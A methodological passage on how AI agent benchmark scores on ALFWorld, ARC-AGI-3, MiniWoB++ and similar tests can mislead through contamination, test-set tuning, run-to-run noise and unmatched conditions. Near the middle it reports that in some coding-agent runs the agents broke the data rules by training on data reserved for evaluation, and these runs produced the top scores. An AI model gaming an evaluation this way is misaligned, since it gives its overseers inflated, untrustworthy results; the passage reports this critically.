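The same question arises for agents that carry lessons from one task to another. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The model solved 64.2% of the tasks without memory, and 64.0% and 64.4% with two earlier memory methods. It solved 72.9% with the paper's new method, which compares several attempts at the same task before saving a lesson. The paper also found that a memory that accumulated lessons without merging or removing any helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory.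 It recommends direct retries as a baseline for such agents, with comparable budgets, feedback and success criteria.

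## When is a first trial really a first exposure?

A first trial shows how an agent handles an unfamiliar task only if nothing has prepared the agent for it. This is hard to guarantee because the agent may have notes from earlier tasks in the same test, its model's training data may include solutions, and its developers may have adjusted it on the test tasks. An agent also learns during the trial, which is a normal part of a first exposure but means that a single trial can include several tries at the hard part.

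### Did ReflexGrad keep notes from one task to the next?

In the first version of their preprint, Kadu and Krishnan reported six successes on nine tasks in Trial 0. The agent hadn't attempted any of the nine before, so each counts as a first exposure in the narrow sense. If it kept notes between tasks, though, the ninth task was less new to it than the first. For example, if an agent learned from one heating task that only the microwave works, it could use that on every later heating task, as if it had been given a demonstration.

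The preprint doesn't make clear whether the agent retrieved notes from earlier tasks during Trial 0. The formula for retrieving memories on task j covers the memories from tasks 1 to j−1, and the algorithm filters them only by strength, so it doesn't exclude notes from other tasks. However, Kadu and Krishnan describe Trial 0 as "without any prior task experience" and analyse retrieval only for Trial 1. They also mention a lesson from the first task that held in later trials, but this doesn't show that the agent had it while working on the other tasks in Trial 0.

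In the revision, the agent's memory resets after every episode, so notes from earlier tasks don't affect the results on 134 tasks. For the first version, rerunning the nine tasks with an empty memory before each one would show whether the agent benefited from such notes. Varying the task order would also help, because an agent that benefits from its notes should do better on later tasks. With only nine tasks, detecting this effect would take many runs.

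### Agents that are meant to learn from earlier tasks

Some agents are designed to carry lessons across tasks. ExpeL (2023) extracts general insights from pairs of past attempts and uses a voting procedure to decide which to keep. As Shalev and colleagues describe it, each new prompt combines these insights with a few selected attempts. In their original forms, ACE's playbook and Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes also build up over many tasks. Even if such an agent has only one trial per task, its score depends on which tasks came before.

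Suppose an agent doesn't know that heating requires a microwave. It fails its first heating task, saves the rule, and solves every later one. Its first-trial success rate is 67% on three heating tasks but 96% on the 23 in ALFWorld's unseen set. Task order can matter even more. Suppose instead that the agent can solve only one of the 23 tasks without the rule, and that it learns the rule only by solving that task. It then solves all 23 if that task comes first, but only one if it comes last.

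Shalev and colleagues study this kind of learning directly. One model attempts a batch of three or five new tasks, a second model rewrites the first one's instructions based on the transcripts, and the first model then attempts a fresh batch. After the first batch, each new task is of a type the first model has already attempted. In the runs that supplied their training data, the fourth rewrite came after 12 or 20 attempts in total.

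The second model was trained on four ALFWorld task types and tested on the other two, Cool & Place and Pick Two & Place. Holding out only individual tasks would have let the model memorise a good set of instructions for each type and reproduce it in the test.

### Solutions in the training data

ALFWorld has been public since 2020, and many papers and code repositories contain solutions to its tasks. A recent model's training data probably includes some of this material, but outsiders can rarely check.

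In the ReflexGrad revision, Kadu and Krishnan state that they used the standard test set of unseen rooms, but they call the list of tasks "train_set_134" in their reproducibility checklist. This may be only a file name, but their counts by task type don't match the standard test set either. If the tasks came from the training games, the model is more likely to have encountered their solutions, because researchers use transcripts of those games to fine-tune agents.

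A different text game gives some evidence of how much such exposure helps. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models zero-shot on 122 text games, 12 of them from ALFWorld. The prompt contained instructions to aim for the highest score, reply with one short command at a time, and try *help* when stuck, but no advice about any particular game. Each game had five runs of at most 100 steps.

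One of the games was *Zork I*, a classic adventure game with many published walkthroughs. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that several models had trained on transcripts of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often mentioned Zork in its reasoning. This evidence is indirect, since the game's opening text usually includes its title. Despite this possible exposure, no model earned more than half of the available points. The leading models had nearly perfect scores in a much simpler game whose opening text listed every correct command. The models seem to have benefited far more from a solution in the prompt than from one in their training data.

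These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may recall solutions better. ALFWorld is also more vulnerable to recall than *Zork I*, because its tasks are short and one remembered fact, such as the rule about the microwave, can decide whether the agent succeeds.

In their workshop slides, Kadu and Krishnan plan two tests of whether the model that scores progress acts as a hidden demonstration. One removes the task description from the scoring prompt, and the other replaces the model with a simple rule. Neither would isolate the effect of memorised facts about ALFWorld. Removing the task description also removes the goal against which progress is scored, and replacing the model removes its common sense along with its knowledge of the game.

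It would be more informative to change the game so that only the stove, not the microwave, heats food. Both appliances are plausible, so a model with no memory of ALFWorld should score about the same on both versions. A much higher score on the original would suggest that the model had learned ALFWorld's rules in training.

### Developers who have seen the test tasks

Developers can learn from repeated trials even when the agent can't. If they run an agent on the test tasks, see where it fails, change a prompt and run it again, the final version's "first trial" reflects what they learned from the earlier ones.

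In the first version, Kadu and Krishnan compared several memory designs by their effect on the headline success rate and did not name a separate set of development tasks. If they chose the final design because it did best on the nine tasks, the 67% is probably too high.

The revision improves on this because Kadu and Krishnan chose the settings on a pilot set that doesn't overlap with the 134 test tasks. They then tested six other combinations on those tasks, each changing one of three settings, and the original combination scored highest. For example, updating the policy every three steps gave 88.1%, against 85.8% for every two and 87.3% for every five. A good pilot would produce this pattern, but so would choosing the settings on the test tasks. Even if the settings made no difference, the original combination would score highest by chance about one time in seven.

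Test tasks can also influence an automatic prompt search. Shalev and colleagues score each rewritten prompt on a fixed set of held-out tasks and keep the best one. The agent remembers nothing from those tasks, but they determine which prompt is chosen, so the winning prompt's score on them is likely to be too high, for the same reason as ReAct's "best of 6".

The best protection is a set of tasks that developers can't see. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 abstract puzzle games, has 25 public games for practice and uses hidden ones for its official scores. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark, announced the first milestone prizes in a contest and reported that one winner found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results. That entry's best run had all of its extra components turned off.

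### How much can an agent learn in one trial?

ReflexGrad is designed to learn within a trial. In one run that Kadu and Krishnan print, the agent must cool a pan and put it on a countertop. It finds cabinet 1 closed, opens it, and sees only a saltshaker. After its third action, its policy includes the instruction to open containers before searching them, which a demonstration could also have taught. After five actions with low progress scores, the slow process produces the suggestion that pans are usually near a stove. The agent finds the pan on a burner and completes the task at step 11.

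This takes a lot of computation. The first version used about 15,000 model calls for nine tasks with four trials each, or roughly 400 calls per trial. The revision used about 100 per trial. During a 15-step trial in the revision, the policy grows from about 150 tokens to 380.

Cui and colleagues point out that ALFWorld has no dead states, which are situations where an earlier mistake has made the task impossible. An agent that fails to heat something with the stove can still try the microwave, so its first trial at the task may include its second or third attempt at heating.

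In the other four families of games in *TALES*, the game can also start over during a run. For example, some science tasks have dead states, and the agent can reset the game on command. The run then continues towards the 100-step limit, with the failed attempt still in the transcript. A single zero-shot run can therefore contain several trials, with memory carried from one to the next.

Even so, the agents often failed to learn from the replies they got. The best model without extended reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 75% on the 12 ALFWorld games. In the most common failure, the agent picked up a loosely related object, then tried to take the right one without putting the first down. An ALFWorld agent can hold only one object, but the reply "Nothing happens" doesn't reveal this.

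### People and AI on their first attempt at a game

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure first exposure. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by acting (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The organisers also had to make sure that the human players were new to the games. For an early preview, they counted only the first run of each visitor to their website. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* acknowledges that some visitors might have played anonymously before logging in. The organisers therefore ran a controlled study with 458 people, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Each person saw a game only once and had one attempt at it. People and AI systems received the same starting prompt and the same list of available actions.

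The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on the study and means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person does so on the first attempt. On the 25 public games, the published counts add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. The 100% is more like a cumulative success rate over repeated attempts, except that the attempts at each game come from different people.

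The benchmark's score is based on the number of actions instead. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

(actions in the human baseline / actions by the AI)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. A level's score can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so the score measures how much experience of the game an AI needs rather than how much computation it uses.

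As of March 2026, frontier systems scored below 1%. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

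| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Newer models may have trained on the public games, so hidden games in the same style may be somewhat familiar to them, though the human players had probably seen other video games too.

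The model had no demonstrations in either condition, but the two columns of the table differ by 36 to 80 points because of what it could retain during the game. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also limited by what it could retain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

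A harness can also let a model build tools as it plays. With access to a code sandbox, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize notes that the human players had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its tools together.

ALFWorld agents also differ in what they retain during a trial. A ReAct agent's context includes the whole transcript so far, while ReflexGrad's includes the last ten steps and any plans from the slow process. Kadu and Krishnan considered a five-step memory but found it too short, because the agent repeated actions that had dropped out of its memory.

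## Could other differences or chance explain the gap?

Differences other than the number of demonstrations and trials could create or hide a 30-point gap. In one study, changing only the language model changed ReAct's success rate on ALFWorld by 56 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between ReflexGrad's first result and the older agents' scores, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because the first version of the ReflexGrad preprint covered only nine tasks.

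### The language model

Kim and colleagues ran several prompting methods on four models, with the same 134 tasks and one demonstration each time:

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |

Switching from ReAct to ReflAct added 31.4 points on the smallest model but only 2.3 on Llama-3.1-70B. Because a method's benefit depends on the model, a reader can't correct for a newer model by subtracting a fixed number of points. In the first version's comparison, ReflexGrad's newer model probably helped it, so the difference in models can't explain why ReflexGrad trailed and may have made the gap smaller.

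The same model and method can also score differently in different laboratories. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, ran ReAct with one demonstration on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Llama-3.1-8B solved 23.1%, eight tasks fewer than in Kim and colleagues' test, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 76.1%, seven tasks fewer. Lu and colleagues used a compressed version of the larger model, which may explain some of its difference. Chance and small differences in the prompts may explain the rest.

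### The step budget

ReflexGrad's success rate on GPT-5 rose from 56.0% with 5 steps to 90.3% with 20. The 5-step figure is doubtful, but even between 10 and 20 steps the rate rose by 14.2 points. Most of that gain came before step 15, and the last five steps added only about three completed tasks.

Other agents may need more steps. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, with a 40-step limit, ReAct with Llama-3.1-70B averaged 19.0 steps per task. If every failed run used all 40 steps, the successful runs averaged about 12. Some of those probably took more than 15 steps and so would have failed under ReflexGrad's budget.

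Extra steps do little to help a stuck agent. Lu and colleagues added a model call after every action to decide whether the agent should give up. With Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average run from 33.4 steps to 9.6, and the agent solved only three fewer tasks.

### Action lists and the rest of the program

Lu and colleagues also noticed that giving the agent a list of valid actions changed success by roughly 10 to 20 points on ALFWorld and on a set of simulated science tasks. They included the list in their prompts to make their results comparable with those of earlier papers.

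A list of commands can replace part of a demonstration. If it contains only commands that work at that moment, it reveals some of the game's rules, for example, that only the microwave heats food.

The harness can matter even more. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs on SWE-bench Verified with their own minimal harness, but 34.9% with the R2E-Gym harness. Sampling settings also mattered, but only for some models. With the minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed.

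### Which tasks the agent attempted

The first version used nine tasks, three each of Cool & Place, Pick Two & Place and Examine in Light. The revision's results by task type suggest that ReflexGrad on GPT-5 would average roughly 86% on this mix, compared with 88% on all 134 tasks. On Qwen-3-8B it would average roughly 70%, compared with 75%. The mix may therefore have lowered ReflexGrad's score by a few points. A less balanced mix could have had a much larger effect, since the agent on Qwen-3-8B solved 91% of Pick & Place tasks but only 50% of Examine in Light tasks.

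A time limit can also change which tasks a model is scored on. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, gave eight small models 12 hours each to play ALFWorld with ReAct prompts. One model got through 29 tasks and another through 103, so their success rates are based on different sets of tasks.

They then used the best of these models to test SALA, a variant of Reflexion, on 14 tasks. They excluded two tasks because the game failed to register that the agents had finished them. Excluding them was reasonable, but it raised SALA's score from 71% to 83%, so a paper that counted such tasks as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour.

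### Model calls per task

Some agents call the model many times before each action. ReflAct makes one call per step, while RAFA, as Kim and colleagues describe it, makes 13: three to propose actions, six to predict what would happen and four to rate the outcomes.

More calls don't reliably raise the success rate, as ReflAct's lead over LATS in the ReflexGrad revision showed. But an agent that needs ten times as many calls for the same score is worse for most purposes, and the success rate alone doesn't show how many calls an agent made.

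The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compared coding agents that used the same model through the same provider. At list prices, one job cost $0.08 with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Most of the gap came from differences in how much input the provider could reuse from earlier calls at a discount.

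### How uncertain is six out of nine?

A *95% confidence interval* is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed rate p̂ on n tasks and z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

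| Result | Tasks solved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReflexGrad, first version, first trial | 6 of 9 | 67% | 35% to 88% |
| ReflexGrad, first version, second trial | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% |
| ReflAct, GPT-4o, one trial | 125 of 134 | 93% | 88% to 96% |
| Reflexion, GPT-3, up to 12 trials | 130 of 134 | 97% | 93% to 99% |

The wider range given earlier for six out of nine, from about 30% to just over 90%, comes from a more cautious method.

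If ReflexGrad and Reflexion had the same true success rate, results as far apart as 6 of 9 and 130 of 134 would occur only about 0.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test). For ReflexGrad and ReflAct, the figure is about 3%. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for either gap. But the 95% interval for Reflexion's lead runs from 9 to 62 percentage points, so the lead could be modest or very large. The calculation also assumes that the nine tasks were randomly sampled from the same kind of tasks as the 134, and they were not.

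Kadu and Krishnan present the rise from 67% on the first trial to 78% on the second as evidence that the agent transfers what it has learned. But the agent solved only one more task on the second trial, and a retry without memory could easily have produced the same gain.

Some of the other percentages in the first version can't come from one run of nine tasks. The table of simpler variants gives 50% for one of them, but four successes out of nine make 44% and five make 56%. The scores of 58%, 52% and 48% in the tests of different ways to compress the agent's memory don't match any number of successes out of nine either. These figures may be averages over several runs or come from a different number of tasks.

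### Noise between runs and uncertainty about tasks

The revision's ten runs of each agent on 134 tasks measure only one of two kinds of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them as follows:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

Chance affects an agent's score in two ways. Some tasks are harder than others, so a different set of 134 tasks would give a different score even if the agent always behaved the same way. The score also varies between runs, because random choices lead the agent to solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

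Wang illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Each model gives the same answers every time, so rerunning the test would always produce the same two-point lead. But with a different 100 questions, each score could easily move by five points, so the lead is almost no evidence of which model is better.

ReflexGrad's 2.7-point lead over LATS on Qwen-3-8B is a case where the distinction matters. Kadu and Krishnan compared the two sets of ten runs with Welch's t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages. They report t ≈ 2.87 and p ≈ 0.010, which means that noise between runs would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time if the methods were equally good on these tasks. Working backwards from t, each average has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. (A *standard error* is the typical distance between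 an estimate and the true value.)

Sampling 134 tasks adds much more uncertainty. At 75% success, the standard error of a single run is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 134) ≈ 3.7 points

This figure includes both kinds of noise. Averaging over ten runs removes most of the noise between runs but only lowers the standard error to about 3.1 points. More runs on the same tasks, however many, could not lower it much further.

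The t-test therefore supports only the conclusion that ReflexGrad, as configured, beats this version of LATS on these 134 tasks. It doesn't show that ReflexGrad would win on another 134 household tasks. If the two agents had faced separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the lead would run from about −6 to +11 points. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the standard unseen tasks take place in only four scenes, and tasks in the same room are likely to be similarly difficult.

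Accounting for noise between runs is enough if someone cares only about a fixed list of tasks, such as Wang's example of a driving test with published questions. But these 134 text games are useful only as a sample of something broader, so accounting for that noise is not enough here.

### How paired tests use shared tasks

The interval from −6 to +11 is too pessimistic, because ReflexGrad and LATS attempted the same tasks. If the set happened to be easy, both scores went up, and this part of the luck cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In symbols, with A and B as two agents' results on a task,

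Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A *paired test* accounts for this by comparing the agents task by task.

Wang calculates how much this helps on HumanEval's 164 problems, for two models that solve about half of them:

| Type of comparison | Smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
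| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work best together because they reduce different kinds of noise. Wang, for example, compares two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired test showed no meaningful difference. A paired test put the better run 1.7 standard errors ahead, which is only suggestive. Also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to a clear 3.5 standard errors.

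Wang also found that on many benchmarks, with one run per agent, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one agent's score. On 134 tasks at 75% success, that standard error is 3.7 points, so a lead would have to reach about 7 points to be convincing. Ten runs per agent lower this threshold, but calculating by how much requires each agent's results on every task.

When each agent attempts each task once and either passes or fails, the simplest paired test is the *sign test*. It ignores tasks that both agents solved or both failed. If the agents are equally good, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either one. At least six such tasks are needed for p < 0.05, and if there are only six, all must favour the same agent. With five, the probability that all favour the same agent by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.

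In the first version of the ReflexGrad preprint, the full agent solved six of nine tasks, while its two processes on their own solved three and four. In the most favorable case, where the full agent solved every task that either process did, its leads of three and two tasks would have p-values of 0.25 and 0.5, so neither lead could be statistically significant. Kadu and Krishnan nevertheless concluded that the tight coupling of the components was "essential".

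Dutta and Hsiao print results for each task, so anyone can run the test on them. They report 83% for SALA and 67% for ReAct, but their table shows ten successes for SALA and nine for ReAct on the 12 tasks they counted, which makes ReAct's score 75%. SALA alone solved three tasks and ReAct alone solved two. That is the most even split possible for five tasks, so there is no evidence of a difference. SALA also had up to nine trials per task. On its first trial it solved eight tasks, one fewer than ReAct. Eight of 12 is 67%, so this count may be the source of the figure reported for ReAct.

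The success rates of ReflAct and ReAct could be strong or weak evidence for ReflAct, depending on how many tasks both agents failed. On GPT-4o, ReflAct failed nine ALFWorld tasks and ReAct failed 20. Kim and colleagues report that ReflAct never failed a task that both ReAct and the agent without thoughts had solved. If ReAct also failed all nine tasks that ReflAct failed, then ReflAct solved 11 tasks that ReAct failed, ReAct solved none that ReflAct failed, and p is about 0.001. If ReAct solved all nine, then ReflAct solved all 20 that ReAct failed, and p is about 0.06.

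### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations ten times each. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run could be noise. Those runs used 500 tasks. With 134 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2.9 points. The t-test in the ReflexGrad revision implies a similar standard deviation of about 2 points.

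The standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero, and for one configuration it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Small numerical differences on the servers can still change a word, and everything the model generates afterwards depends on that word. With DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at zero, both very early in a long transcript.

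Results on single tasks vary far more than averages do. In *SaaS-Bench*, the same model earned none of 28 points on a business task in one run and 19 in another. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to long tasks having many points where an early choice can change the steps that follow. In *ORAgentBench*, an agent solved an average of 13.7% of one group of 34 planning problems over three runs. It solved 11 of them at least once but only one in all three runs.

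When a benchmark has few tasks, one of them can determine the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on a single task in that family. If the family had five or six tasks, that one task would account for the entire lead. In *AgentLens*, about 60% of the variation in the overall score came from scenarios that the agent passed on some runs and failed on others.

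Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. The score was the probability that the resulting predictor ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 that separated the averages of the six combinations. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

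A larger model from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average, and with so many runs this gain was clearly real. But if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Reporting the best run would have been worse than reporting a random one. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on how it could use the data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores.

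Even hundreds of runs couldn't show how well the results would carry over to new data, because the main scores came from 2006 flights, the same year as the flights the agents had used to check their work. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same predictors on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained.

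## What can be concluded from an unmatched comparison?

An unmatched comparison can usually only narrow the difference between two agents to a range, and that range often includes zero, so either agent could be better. The main exception is when the agent with less help scores higher, because it would normally score higher under equal conditions too. The calculations below treat every score as exact, so chance adds further uncertainty.

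### The range that two scores allow

Suppose agent A solves 67% of tasks with no demonstrations and one trial, while agent B solves 97% with two demonstrations and up to 12 trials. These are ReflexGrad's score in the first version of the preprint and the original Reflexion's score. If both agents had the same model and tasks, the notation would need only the method, the demonstrations and the trials:

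S(A, 0, 1) = 67 and S(B, 2, 12) = 97

A matched comparison requires B's score under A's conditions, S(B, 0, 1), which nobody measured. If demonstrations and extra trials never lower a score, it is at most 97. The published numbers don't rule out anything between 0 and 97, so A's lead under its own conditions could be anywhere in this range:

67 − 97 = −30 ≤ S(A, 0, 1) − S(B, 0, 1) ≤ 67 − 0 = +67

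Researchers could also match the conditions by giving A the same help that B had. S(A, 2, 12) must lie between 67 and 100, so A's lead would be between −30 and +3. This range is narrower and mostly favours B, because A can gain at most 33 points. But it still includes zero, and it applies to performance with examples and retries, not to performance on a first exposure.

The economist Charles Manski developed this way of reasoning, called partial identification, in work such as *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). A typical problem is estimating the effect of job training on wages, when nobody can observe what a person who took the training would have earned without it, or the reverse. Manski calculates the range of answers that fit the data and a few stated assumptions, instead of assuming enough to get a single number. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range but are harder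 to believe.

The assumption about trials is safe because extra trials can't lower cumulative success. The assumption that demonstrations don't lower scores is less safe, because an example in the prompt has lowered some agents' scores. Without that assumption, S(B, 0, 1) could be as high as 100, and A's lead could be anywhere from −33 to +67.

More data can narrow the range without new assumptions. Shinn and colleagues' baseline, which retried tasks without reflections, finished at about 75%. This baseline and Reflexion are the same agent on the first trial, so Reflexion's first-trial score was probably no higher than about 75%. If the demonstrations didn't lower its score, it would also have scored at most about 75% without them, which cuts its largest possible lead over A from 30 points to about 8. The real agents also differed in model and tasks, so this smaller range still doesn't isolate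 the difference between the two methods.

### Two worlds with the same published scores

Two invented sets of results show why the direction of the difference is unknown. Both contain the same two published scores.

| World | Conditions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | no demonstrations, 1 trial | 67% (published) | 40% |
| World 1 | 2 demonstrations, 12 trials | 99% | 97% (published) |
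| World 2 | no demonstrations, 1 trial | 67% (published) | 85% |
| World 2 | 2 demonstrations, 12 trials | 80% | 97% (published) |

In World 1, B depends heavily on its example and its extra trials. Without an example, it tries to heat food on the stove, and it often needs several trials to find an object. A works out how to heat food and find objects during its first trial, and it is the better agent under both sets of conditions.

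In World 2, B uses the microwave without being shown that it needs to and solves most tasks on the first trial, so the demonstrations and retries add only 12 points. A tends to get stuck at the same place in every trial, so it gains little from retrying. B is better under both sets of conditions. A paper that reported only the 67% and the 97% would be the same in both worlds.

There may also be no single better agent, because the ranking can change with the conditions. If B scored 50% without examples or retries and A scored 90% with them, A would be better in the first condition and B in the second.

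### When the agent with less help wins

Now suppose the scores were the other way round, with A solving 97% without help and B solving 67% with it. If the help didn't hurt B, then

S(A, 0, 1) = 97 > 67 = S(B, 2, 12) ≥ S(B, 0, 1)

and A would win a comparison without help by at least 30 points. It would also win by at least 30 points if both agents had demonstrations and retries, provided that these didn't hurt A.

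This reasoning works only if every relevant difference favours the loser. If an agent wins with fewer demonstrations but a newer model, the newer model might explain the whole lead.

ReflexGrad's lead over LATS on Qwen-3-8B nearly meets this condition, because LATS had a demonstration and made more model calls. If neither the demonstration nor the extra calls hurt LATS, ReflexGrad would lead by at least 2.7 points in a comparison without demonstrations.

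Kadu and Krishnan report no run of LATS without the demonstration, so the demonstration's effect is untested. ReflexGrad's lead of 2.7 points amounts to about four of the 134 tasks, and it would disappear in a matched comparison if the demonstration had made LATS fail that many tasks it would otherwise have solved. This is possible but unlikely, since a suitable demonstration could give LATS the knowledge about appliances that ReflexGrad lacked.

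The result against Tree of Thoughts is stronger. Both agents made about 100 calls per task, and the demonstration would have to have lowered Tree of Thoughts' score by 5.7 points, or about eight tasks, to account for ReflexGrad's lead. ReflexGrad's lead over Self-Refine is larger, at 6.7 points, but Self-Refine made only about 55 calls per task, so ReflexGrad had more computation. Each agent therefore had an advantage, and the argument fails. ReflexGrad also had thresholds chosen on a pilot set, an advantage over all three rivals.

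### Why "competitive" doesn't follow from a loss

When the agent with less help scores lower, the difference in help might explain the gap, but the scores alone don't show how much of it. A student who gets 67 in an exam without notes could be as good as a classmate who gets 97 with them, depending on how much the notes helped the classmate.

To call A competitive with B, an author has to decide how small a gap counts as competitive and show that the help accounts for the rest. With a margin of 5 points, the demonstrations and extra trials would have to be worth at least 25 points to B:

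S(B, 2, 12) − S(B, 0, 1) ≥ 25

This claim is about B, so the natural way to check it is to run B without demonstrations or retries. An estimate from another agent is a poor substitute, because how much they help varies so much between agents.

In the first version of their preprint, Kadu and Krishnan acknowledged that "direct comparison is not straightforward" between their result and the older scores, but in the next sentence they wrote that the result "validates" that their design enables "competitive first-exposure performance". The result can't validate that claim if the scores aren't directly comparable.

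### How extra trials changed a ranking on web tasks

*A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests an agent that is given no demonstrations on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. On each screen, the model plans all the actions it can take there in a single call. After a failed trial, the model identifies its earliest wrong action and suggests a replacement. In the next trial, the agent repeats the steps before the mistake and then carries out the replacement. The program also removes the identifier of anything the agent has wrongly clicked, which makes the model less likely to click it again.

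The comparison covers this agent, two agents that had demonstrations (RCI and AdaPlanner), and CC-Net, which was trained on a large number of human demonstrations. The table shows each system's average success on the tasks that all of them attempted.

| Agent | Single-screen tasks (16) | Multi-screen tasks (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot agent, one trial | 95.3% | 73.5% |
| Zero-shot agent, several trials | 97.3% (3 trials) | 87.3% (5 trials) |
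| RCI | 96.1% | 85.8% |
| AdaPlanner | 96.5% | 89.7% |
| CC-Net | 95.1% | 97.2% |

On single-screen tasks, the zero-shot agent scores below both few-shot agents when it gets one trial and above both when it gets three. On multi-screen tasks, the extra trials move it from 12.3 points behind RCI to 1.5 points ahead, but it remains behind AdaPlanner. A reader who saw only one of the zero-shot agent's results could rank it above or below RCI, depending on which trial count was reported.

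The score of 97.3% doesn't show that the zero-shot agent would outperform the baselines under equal conditions, because it had fewer demonstrations but also three trials. Limiting the agent to one trial doesn't match the conditions exactly either, because RCI can revise its plan once and AdaPlanner can revise its plan during the run using detailed feedback from the environment.

Other differences favoured the few-shot agents. They read the web page's code, which sometimes included content that a user would see only after a click, such as the text behind a "more" button. Li and colleagues found this problem in 5 of the 13 multi-screen tasks they examined and hid such content from their own agent. The agents also used different language models, PaLM 2 for the zero-shot agent and GPT-3.5 for RCI.

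The differences on single-screen tasks are also small. The zero-shot agent attempted 25 versions of each task, or 400 in all, so a difference of 1.2 percentage points is about five attempts. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size for either side.

In *click-widget*, one of the easiest tasks, a retry can take the place of a demonstration. The agent might have to click on a text widget, but the game doesn't accept text areas or input fields, which many people would call text widgets. Without an example, the agent has to find this out by trying. Its success rate rose from 64% with one trial to 96% with three, while it solved the other nine single-step tasks every time on the first trial.

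Li and colleagues write in their abstract that their agent is "on par with prior best models" on complex tasks. They mention the other agents' demonstrations and extra screen information but not that their own agent had five trials. With one trial, their agent was 12 to 16 points behind the few-shot agents on those tasks.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on the same exam

The conditions of a test can also reverse the ranking of two language models that simply answer questions. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects:

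| Conditions | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples (5-shot) | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| 32 reasoned answers (CoT@32) | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

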